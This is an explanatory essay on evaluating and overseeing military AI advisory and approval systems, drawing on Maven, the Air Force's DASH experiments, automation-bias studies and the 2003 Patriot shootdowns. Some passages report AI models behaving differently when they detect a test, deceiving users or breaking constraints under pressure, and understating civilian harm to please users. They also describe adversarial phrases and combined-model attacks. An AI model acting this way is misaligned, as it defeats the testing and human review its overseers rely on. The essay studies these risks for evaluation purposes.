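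Armed forces already set standards of evidence for aircraft. The Air Force's test master plans contain thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). However, the report concluded that the Air Force had not yet developed a standard and repeatable process for testing AI.

The limit on misses should depend mainly on whether officers will keep reading the unflagged reports closely. If they do, even a 20% miss rate could be acceptable. A headquarters can't yet know how its officers will behave, so a cautious one would set a limit strict enough for officers who skim.

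Thresholds also become unreliable if evaluators keep checking the results and stop when they look good. Suppose the plan calls for 299 urgent reports with no misses, and the assistant misses one. The evaluators extend the test to 473 reports, where the table above allows one miss, and after a second miss they extend it to 628, where two are allowed. Each of these tests is valid when it is the only one planned. If they are used in sequence, the chance of passing an assistant with a true miss rate of 1% rises from 5% to 7.6% with the first extension and 9.3% with the second, though the evaluators would still report 95% confidence to the decision maker.

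Evaluators can check the results early if they plan for it. One simple method divides the 5% between two planned looks. The first look then requires 368 clean urgent reports instead of 299, and the second must also meet a stricter limit than it would alone. This is worth doing when an early pass would save weeks. Evaluators can stop at any time if the assistant is plainly failing, since stopping for that reason cannot lead to a bad system being promoted.

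### Cases that are not independent

The 3/n rule treats 299 urgent reports as 299 independent trials. But an attack on a convoy may produce five reports in the same unit's shorthand, which the assistant will tend to catch or miss together. If the 299 reports came from about 60 incidents, and the assistant always caught or missed all the reports from an incident, evaluators would have only about 60 independent trials, and the bound would be about 4.9% instead of 1%. If the correlation within each incident were 0.5, they would have the equivalent of about 100 independent trials, by a common approximation, and the bound would be about 3%.

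*Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) notes in its overview of testing methods that a language model can give different answers to the same input. Evaluators should therefore run some reports more than once to see whether the assistant's answers change. Repeat runs don't enlarge the sample, however, so 59 reports run five times each still count as 59.

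The problem is worse with agents. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, including that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Agents can violate this assumption because their early choices affect what they do later, and if they keep a memory, an error in one task can cause an error in the next. Testers who treat these correlated errors as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in their results. Richard and colleagues inferred their conclusions from published methods and ran no new experiments, and classified programs may have solutions that their analysis does not cover.

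One recommendation is to first measure how much an agent's results vary when nothing has changed, by running the same task repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory. Otherwise evaluators may mistake noise for improvement. In research cited with that recommendation, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the variation from one run to the next.

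### Doubtful ground truth

Errors in the ground truth limit what a run with no misses can prove. Suppose 1% of the reports that evaluators labeled urgent were really routine. A perfect assistant would leave those unflagged, and evaluators would count each one as a miss. Over 299 reports, it would have a 95% chance of at least one such false miss, which would make it fail the test for a miss rate below 1%. Conversely, labeling urgent reports as routine hides real misses, particularly if the assistant and the evaluators misread the same abbreviations.

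A panel of officers can settle 300 disputed reports but probably not 5,000, so for larger samples evaluators may use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues report that these judges' verdicts can change when someone rewords the scoring instructions without changing their meaning. In one experiment they cite, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They consider model judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

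### Changes in the enemy, the setting and the model

The bound applies only to the mix of reports in the shadow run, and an enemy will try to change that mix. If someone finds a phrase that makes the assistant treat a sighting as routine, its miss rate on reports containing that phrase could be 100%, even if it missed very few reports in the shadow run. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, gives the example of surveillance software watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks, a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He recommends testing the system on thousands of ambiguous scenarios like this one and having "red teams" try to fool it. This advice is sound, although Callahan works for Scale AI, a vendor with its own model-evaluation projects.

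Attackers may also succeed against models used together, even if each seemed safe alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by using two models together, though each model produced them less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. If the field-report assistant uses one model to read reports and another to rank them, evidence that each model is safe alone does not show that the assistant is safe.

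Ordinary changes can also make the evidence out of date. The Department of Defense advises testers to keep comparing the inputs a system receives with those used to build and test it, because a new mission or a change in enemy tactics can degrade its performance. A system with memory can change even when its inputs and software do not. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that tracks ships at sea across successive watches and passes on its own inferences mixed with real observations. The accumulated inferences come to affect what the agent does, but nothing prompts a retest because nobody has installed a new version.

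O'Brien advises testers to repeat their tests as the system updates, because small changes can noticeably affect performance. At the quieter headquarters, 299 urgent reports take 37 days, so if the vendor releases a new version every month, the evaluators will never finish testing one before the next arrives.

The headquarters could freeze the version it tested, but it would then go without improvements. It could also run each new version on the archived reports overnight and repeat the full shadow run only if the answers differ by more than a set amount. For systems with memory, Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system and periodically giving it a sample of live inputs to see how far the working system has drifted from it. None of this is possible in one of the three situations that Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe, where the buyer can test a commercial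 product only once, before purchase, and the vendor keeps the model closed.

### Models that recognize a test

Some language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Testing on more cases does not correct for this, because the bound depends on the assistant treating test reports like real ones.

Shadow operation has an advantage over written tests here because it uses real reports, but the assistant may still find clues that it is being evaluated, such as last year's dates in a replay, a disabled send function, or an instruction to log its answers for evaluators. Evaluators can remove as many of these clues as possible, then run the same reports with and without the remaining ones and compare the flags. They can also keep scoring the assistant after promotion. If its miss rate rises as soon as its flags become visible, that would be a reason to demote it, whatever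 the cause.

Pressure can also change a model's behavior. In benchmarks that Richard and colleagues cite, many leading models broke their constraints or deceived their users over several steps when testers pressured them to reach a goal. A shadow run during a quiet month could miss this behavior. The same paper cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's July 2026 disclosures of failures in their own evaluation programs as a sign that testing the underlying models remains an open problem even for the companies that build them.

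### When there are too few cases

A headquarters may never see 299 cases of the most serious events. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) suggests that a safety-critical military system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and that simulation will make testing on that scale more feasible. Simulation can also supply reports of rare conditions. However, the Department of Defense warns that a feature missing from the simulation may cause failures in the real setting, and that machine-learning models can depend on features that people would consider irrelevant. A bound calculated from 3,000 simulated casualty reports therefore applies only to the assistant's performance in the simulation.

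Published benchmarks offer little evidence about whether a defense system is ready to advise. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, but found that only about 2% of such studies concerned defense. Most of those covered text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, which have little to do with a task like reading field reports.

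Statisticians have a different answer, which is to combine the data with what people already know. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, saying that when no failure has occurred, it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism of the 3/n rule compounds when people combine several bounds. If an evacuation request depends on four components, each with a 1% bound, adding the bounds gives 4%, but all four components are very unlikely to be at their worst plausible rate at once.

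Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of clean reports needed. If experts judge that what they know about the assistant is equivalent to 100 clean urgent reports, the headquarters needs 199 more to support "below 1%", instead of 299. But somebody has to justify the 100. Good results from the same version at a similar headquarters might do so. A vendor's laboratory results are much weaker grounds, since the kidney model described earlier did well in development but no better than chance when it first ran silently. A careful evaluator would publish the bound both with and without the expert judgment, so that the decision maker can see how much depends on it.

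Using a system in the field can supply further cases. The National Academies committee was certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. Richard and colleagues conclude that some evidence about agents can be obtained only in service, so the decision to field one has to be ongoing, with evidence that expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. This is a reasonable answer to a shortage of cases, but it means that soldiers bear part of the risk of the test. It is easier to defend for advisory mode, where an officer can still read every report, than for modes that give the system more authority.

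Richard and colleagues also find that the documented record can support narrow claims about such systems but not broad ones. For the assistant, a narrow claim might be that version 2.3 missed none of 299 urgent reports from 180 separate incidents in three named brigades. If each incident counts as one trial, this result supports a miss rate below about 1.7% for those brigades. The claim would lapse if the assistant were updated, the report format changed or a fourth brigade were added.

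## What may an advisory system do, and how does its advice change decisions?

Once duty officers can see the assistant's flags on their screens, its errors can affect the people who sent the reports, even though it still cannot send a message or edit a record. Before showing officers the flags, a headquarters has to decide what the assistant may advise on and find out whether officers make better decisions with its advice than without it.

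### Bounds on advice

A narrow permission is easier to test than a broad one. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that works out from an image which areas an observer such as a sniper could see. It contrasts this tool with early demonstrations of language-model products that resembled an all-purpose "battle buddy". These could identify enemy units, analyze intelligence and propose plans from one chat window. They could also send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle, which isn't advice.

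A narrow permission for the field-report assistant might cover flagging urgent reports and summarizing them. It would name the software version, the brigades whose reports the assistant may read, and the officers who may use it. It would exclude any condition the shadow run did not cover, such as radio interference. CSET proposes training operators on a system's limitations and requiring those involved in lethal operations to pass an examination.

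A chat window makes such limits hard to keep. An officer could type "Which road is safest tonight?" and would probably get a fluent answer, although nobody has tested the assistant on choosing routes. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to use a system beyond its tested tasks in this way when nobody has told them which tasks it passed in testing. A headquarters could replace the chat window with two buttons, one for each permitted task.

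Each flag should also open the original report and highlight the words that prompted the flag, so the officer can check the highlighted line in a few seconds. An explanation written by the assistant can't replace the report because, as CSET warns, language models can fabricate justifications.

The assistant should show how likely each flag is to be urgent, and evaluators can use the shadow log to check whether those probabilities are accurate. Of 100 flags marked as 80% likely to be urgent, about 80 should turn out to be urgent. In the earlier example, the assistant raised 30 flags in a day and 16 were right, so its average stated probability should have been about 53%. If most of those flags were marked 90%, the display would encourage officers to trust the assistant too much.

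The assistant should decline to assess reports outside its bounds. A model may not detect that a report is unlike anything in its tests, so ordinary software should first check what it can, such as the report's language, format and brigade. The screen should also distinguish "not assessed" from "not urgent". If interference garbles 20 reports and the assistant leaves them blank, a busy officer may take them for routine.

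The ban on sending or changing anything also has to cover the software connected to the assistant. Suppose another program schedules drone flights and gives priority to any road the assistant has flagged. The flags then change the flight schedule without a person's approval, so the assistant is no longer advisory, even though nobody changed its permissions.

### From summarizing to recommending

Advice can take several forms, and some leave the officer much less to decide than others.

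| Form of advice | What the officer sees | What the officer still decides | How an error can escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | A paragraph on the last hour's reports | What matters and what to do about it | The summary omits a detail |
| Flagging | Every report, with some marked | Which reports are urgent and what to do | An unmarked report gets a quicker reading |
| Ranking | Reports in order of urgency | How far down the list to go, and what to do | A report near the bottom waits until the shift ends |
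| Recommending | One proposed action, or a few | Whether to agree | Better alternatives never appear |

This order is only rough. An officer who doubts a flag can check it by reading one report, but to find what a summary left out, the officer has to read everything it covers. A bad summary can therefore mislead more than a recommendation with its reasons attached. Ranking matters most when time is short. If officers can deal with only 12 of 20 urgent reports before the shift ends, the ranking largely determines which eight wait.

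*AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes how these forms combine in targeting. In its example, a system gives analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already on station, and the system offers one with a larger blast radius. A commander and a military lawyer still weigh the choice, but they choose among options the system selected and judge them by its estimate of the harm.

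Probasco and colleagues want additional scrutiny for predictions unless they rest on well-understood physical laws, as predictions of a missile's impact point do. No amount of data removes the uncertainty about where an enemy will move next. A headquarters could therefore require separate approval for each form of advice, so that an assistant with a good record of flagging reports would still need approval before being used to predict attacks.

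### What Maven does

Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, gives advice in all four forms. Palantir is its main software integrator. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map that combines feeds from drones, satellites, radar and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and language models answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Once a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.

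In Maven, the user can then order the strike from the same screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a workflow that carries a strike request through the chain of command for approval. These last steps belong to human-approval mode, even though Maven is commonly called a decision-support system. A permission that covered Maven as a whole would therefore cover both advisory and human-approval use.

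The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) relays Bloomberg's account of a test that summer. An AI program identified a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps' first experiment did not go especially well.

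The corps then improved Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, with a new round of development every 90 days. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to fix it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, which is the simplest form of demotion and depends on someone noticing the drop.

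### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted claim about Maven, that 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, appears to come from Probasco's 2024 paper. She wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had matched the performance of the Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

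Later sources repeat the claim less carefully. CSIS quotes the passage but applies it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and shorten it to "20 do the work of 2,000". The shorter form suggests that both groups did the same job. The original compares a cell in an exercise with one in a war two decades earlier, and satellites, networks and weapons also changed in those years. The 2024 paper's account of the comparison omits how performance was matched and how many errors either cell made. The comparison supports the view that Maven saves a great deal of labor, but it does not establish a ratio of a hundred to one, and it concerns an older version of Maven.

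Army leaders hoped units would go further and choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

### Sixty percent and eighty-four percent

By contrast, Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the corps. How well people perform with an advisory system's help is a more useful measure, though writers often cite these figures as evidence that the AI is worse than the people it advises.

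In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on AI-enabled targeting, described a recent test to an online audience. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the algorithms alone scored 44%, people alone about 85%, and people using the AI's cues about where to look more than 95%. The time required fell from over 320 minutes to about an hour because analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometers of imagery.

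The 2021 test suggests that an algorithm can help analysts who are better at the task than it is. It can do so if its errors differ from theirs and are easy to dismiss on a second look. But O'Callaghan was describing his own program, and the magazine doesn't report the number of images or analysts. It also calls the lower figures "precision" without defining the term. The AI's 44% could therefore mean that most of its detections were wrong or that it missed most of the targets, and these faults would affect an analyst very differently.

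Both sets of figures are historical. CSIS wrote in 2026 that Maven had by all accounts improved dramatically, but it cited features and user numbers rather than accuracy data. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it had about 80,000 a year later from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. User numbers are weak evidence of accuracy, particularly when commanders can order their staffs to use a system.

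### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force has published more about the tools in its DASH experiments. It ran three of these in 2025, each on a different part of battle management.

| Experiment | Task | Published comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object | Average decision time fell sevenfold |
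| DASH 2 | Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | Plans in about 10 seconds against 16 minutes; error rates similar |
| DASH 3 | Drafting complete courses of action | Plans in under a minute against 19 minutes; best tool's plans 97% valid against 48% |

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, gave the figure for the first experiment to the Dayton Daily News for *Air Force advances AI tools*. An earlier Breaking Defense report, apparently on the same experiment, cited the Air Force's initial analysis that people with the tools handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions.

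DASH 2 had a sensible design for testing advice. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that developers first watched crews work without machines and built tools around what they saw. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the project, said the software produced 10 plans to the human team's three. The official account gives a ratio of 30 to one, so the two figures presumably count different things.

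Some of the plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* cites one that proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for the weather. Claude told reporters that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

That check may be harder than it sounds. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody could read 300 solutions while a target is moving. DefenseScoop reports that the tools ranked the solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent. A crew in a hurry would look at the first few, so its decision would depend heavily on the ranking. The accuracy of the top-ranked solutions therefore matters more than the average accuracy of all 6,000.

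The 97% from DASH 3 has another limit, because it measures the plans the best tool wrote, while an advisory system's value depends on the plans crews choose after seeing its suggestions. Drafting a course of action is also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's model, according to Breaking Defense. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told the Air Force's Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. More trust is useful if the tool deserves it, but crews could also get used to its errors.

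The Air Force continued the work in 2026 with a battle-management test called MASH, in which it observed faster decisions and better human-machine teaming (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In a later DASH sprint, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew while researchers collected data on workload. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* quotes Frost's conclusion that a well-designed team of people and machines frees operators' mental resources. A lower workload is useful, but it could also mean that operators are checking less.

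### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead an officer to overlook an urgent report because the assistant did not flag it, or to act on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, observed both errors among students doing a simulated flight task, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid and some without. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that it failed to mention, and they followed its wrong instructions even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

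Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security task in which they identified aircraft with help from a decision aid described as either a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and a description of the aid as highly competent also made a difference.

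The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a headquarters. If the pattern holds there, a one-hour introduction to the assistant could lead wary officers to trust it too much. Training would have to show officers the assistant's mistakes, ideally on reports they have read themselves.

Language models add a difficulty because their wrong answers are as well written as their right ones. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, those using it worked faster and produced better answers. On a business problem chosen to lie outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than consultants without it. Many of these educated professionals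 accepted a plausible wrong answer even without the pressures of combat.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments.

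O'Callaghan's figures fit the first pattern, because his analysts outperformed the algorithm and improved with its help. DASH 3 could fit the second if crews had to choose among plans much better than their own. Frost expects human-machine teams to outperform any person or machine working alone. The pooled experiments give a reason to doubt this, though few of them resemble battle management, and only a direct test would settle the question.

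### How a good adviser can make decisions worse

On the day described earlier, the assistant caught 16 of the 20 urgent reports and the officers caught 14, including three of the assistant's four misses. Results after promotion to the advisory stage depend on how officers treat the flags and how closely they read the unflagged reports.

| What the officers do | Correct flags acted on, of 16 | Unflagged urgent reports caught, of 4 | Total caught, of 20 |
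|---|---|---|---|
| Work without the assistant | – | – | 14 |
| Act on every correct flag and read the rest as before | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Act on every correct flag and skip the rest | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Dismiss a quarter of the correct flags and skip the rest | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The assistant is equally accurate in the last three rows, yet the headquarters catches five more urgent reports than before in one case and two fewer in another. If officers stop reading unflagged reports and act on fewer than seven in eight of the correct flags, they catch fewer urgent reports than they did alone. That could easily happen, because 14 of the day's 30 flags were false alarms, and people who see many false alarms learn to dismiss flags.

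False alarms can also do harm when officers believe them. If the headquarters has three drones and sends two to check false alarms, an urgent sighting may have to wait even though an officer read it correctly.

Another risk takes months to appear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that officers who repeatedly defer to a system may lose the ability to make complex assessments without it. Results would then look better in the first month of advisory mode than in the twelfth, and officers would be least prepared to work alone when a network failure forced them to.

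### Testing officers and assistant together

To find out which row of the table applies, evaluators have to compare officers who have the assistant with those who don't. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosts DASH, told SIGNAL Media that a new capability "has got to be measured against something".

The headquarters could choose at random which shifts have the assistant switched on. Otherwise, a commander would be tempted to switch it on for the busiest nights, and the comparison would mix the effect of the advice with the effect of the workload. Evaluators would count misses and false alarms, and measure how long officers take to act, on shifts with and without the assistant. They would also score the assistant's own flags to tell bad advice from good advice that officers ignored.

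Suppose officers alone catch 70% of urgent reports and evaluators want to detect an improvement to 80% with the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 290 urgent reports handled with the assistant and 290 without. At 20 urgent reports a day, that takes 29 days, or longer if a few officers handle most of the reports, because results from the same officer are not independent.

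The assistant makes too few errors on live shifts to show how officers handle them. Evaluators can add errors in a replay, where nobody gets hurt, by removing correct flags and inserting wrong ones. They then measure how often officers follow the assistant into a mistake they would not have made alone. The rate of planted errors should stay close to the real rate. If half the flags are wrong, officers will soon stop trusting any of them, and evaluators will learn little about how officers treat an assistant that is usually right.

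After promotion, the headquarters could run one shift in ten without the assistant. This would preserve the officers' skills, show whether those skills are declining, and provide a current baseline when the vendor updates the model. The officers on that shift might miss urgent reports that the assistant would have caught, so the commander has to accept a small, known risk. For reports where a miss could kill someone, a replayed shift would be a better choice.

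### Is advice low-risk?

Officials often present advisory systems as safe because a person makes the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. CSIS goes further and says that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing the quality of judgment, on the grounds that users can validate the AI's labels. But the ability to validate labels only shows that users have a chance to exercise judgment, not how well they do so.

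Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that advice shapes lethal decisions without rules to match its influence. Advisory software falls outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and they say it has had little policy scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that it preserves human judgment. They argue that a person may formally authorize a strike after the system has framed the choice, and may have no time to verify its output. They also list faults that a person at the end of the process might not catch, such as a model that understates likely civilian harm because its users want to proceed.

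Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, similarly told GZERO Media (2026) that the process behind commanders' decisions has become so fast that their ability to cross-check it is quietly eroding.

Defenders of these systems can reply that unaided staffs also make terrible mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, and note that mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous processes. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as a manual process with many opportunities for error, so a commander who refuses the advice keeps the old risks. Users also do not always defer to the advice, as the operators who switched off failing algorithms show.

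The two sides agree more on remedies than on conclusions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI recommends targets or force, careful human review of every AI-generated target, and records that investigators can follow. CSET proposes that units appoint officers to document flaws and user mistakes, as the services already do for accidents. Review at every stage is the hardest demand to reconcile with the purpose of these systems, because it would use up some of the time they save.

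The objection convincingly rebuts the idea that a system is low-risk merely because it cannot act. An advisory system that wrongly flags a fuel request wastes an hour, but one that puts a wrong entry on a target list can get people killed. The objection does not show, however, that advice makes decisions worse. For Maven, the public evidence on that question is still essentially one officer's summary of a 2021 test, which is not enough to establish how much the advice helps or harms.

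For some decisions, such a comparison may never be possible. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) consider AI advice on whether to go to war in *Integrators at war*. If a government attacks first because a system interpreted troop movements as preparations for an invasion, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It is then nearly impossible to prove that the advice was wrong, and there is no ground truth for scoring the system or the leaders who relied on it. A government could still have the system count the vehicles and show when they moved, which analysts can check against the pictures, and leave people to judge what the movements mean.

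## When is human approval a real check?

In human-approval mode, the field-report assistant's draft requests go out only if an officer approves them. This protects people from the assistant's mistakes only to the extent that officers notice and stop wrong requests. If an officer approves every request, the approval step delays requests without preventing any mistakes.

### The approval gate

An approval gate controls a single action, whereas the gates described earlier control a system's move to a new mode. The assistant submits a fully specified request, which software blocks until a person with the right authority approves it. A request for a casualty evacuation, for example, states which helicopter unit should fly, to what map reference, for how many casualties and by what time. If it said only "arrange an evacuation", the assistant could settle those details after the officer had approved.

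The approval covers that action only. If the assistant later changes one digit of the map reference, the software should treat the result as a new request. Approval also expires, because a landing site that was quiet at 14:00 may be under fire by 14:40. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, similarly requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, and otherwise to stop or get further input from the operator.

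Refusing a request should take no more effort than approving it, and should not count against the reviewer. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, tired officers will approve. They will also lean toward approving if their commander counts requests cleared per hour, or if a refused draft keeps coming back until somebody accepts it. A headquarters can make approving and refusing equally easy, then ask for reasons later for a sample of both. Wrongly refusing an evacuation request could still seriously harm a casualty, so a refused request should go straight to an officer who can write a correct one.

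Human approval can stop only what the system proposes. If the assistant drafts a request for every flag on the day described earlier, a careful officer can refuse the 14 requests that come from false alarms. But the assistant drafts nothing for the four cases it misses, so the officer has no request to review.

### What the reviewer needs

An officer who sees only the draft can check little more than its format. To judge whether the request is right, the officer needs independent evidence, such as the original report, a radio call to the unit or a position from a separate tracking system. A second screen that draws on the same database as the assistant does not help the officer catch errors in that database.

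The officer also needs enough time to make that radio call and enough competence to recognize an implausible request, which requires staying able to do the job without the assistant. Finally, the officer needs the authority to refuse. If a senior officer can have the request sent anyway, or if the reviewing officer may only raise concerns, the reviewing officer is only advising whoever makes the decision.

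Having more of one of these does not make up for lacking another. An expert with a full hour still can't detect a wrong map reference if it appears only in the assistant's draft.

### Reviewer load and the errors that remain

The Army hopes to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, as mentioned earlier, and the number of reviewers this would require depends on how long each review takes. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 proposals take 5.6 hours to review, so six reviewers can keep up. At five minutes each, they take 83.3 hours and need 84 reviewers. These are minimums, since they assume that proposals arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If reviewers can spend only 80% of each hour reviewing, the numbers rise to seven and 105.

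The same calculation gives the review time for a given number of staff. A headquarters that assigns six people to review 1,000 proposals an hour leaves them an average of less than 22 seconds for each one, even if its rules require careful scrutiny.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, and that reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. They approve 855 good proposals and 50 wrong ones, or 905 in all. The table compares this with other levels of review.

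| Review | Wrong proposals passed | Good proposals refused | Total passed | Share of passed proposals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Reviewers catch half the errors | 50 | 45 | 905 | 5.5% |
| Reviewers catch 90% of the errors | 10 | 45 | 865 | 1.2% |

If reviewers catch half the errors, the error rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. Because a person has approved the remaining 905 proposals, the people who act on them may check them less than they would have checked the machine's raw output.

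Reviewers can become less useful as the system improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong, the same reviewers catch five errors and refuse about 50 good proposals. Refusing ten good proposals for each error caught might be acceptable for air strikes, where a wrong approval can kill civilians and a refused target can often wait, but it would be hard to justify for medical evacuations. Reviewers would also see only one error in every 100 proposals, which makes it hard to stay alert.

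### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, a form of human-approval mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

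When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies had supported that advice, because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley writes that the Army's satisfaction with the results led it to rely on the mode more than it should have.

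On March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. *Machine Failing* (2024), citing the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defense rules, that a failure of the Tornado's identification equipment had contributed, and that there was no single cause. US Central Command also concluded that the crew had acted within its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

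These accounts do not establish whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it was in "autonomous mode" but links this to the battery's communications, so the phrase appears to mean that the battery was working alone. In either firing mode, the crew had a minute to act and little evidence beyond the classification on their own screen. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, an Australian Army article, argues that a complete picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to override the system. They would have known, for example, that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's identification equipment was working.

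After the shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley writes that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

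This improvised check lacked most of the features of an approval gate. The director's order didn't name a target or approve an engagement, but it removed the only barrier to one. An approval prompt such as "Fire at this track?" would have shown him what he was about to authorize. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he attributed the recommendation to hindsight.

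The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined the wider causes. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Poor links between air defense systems could leave a battery "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion.

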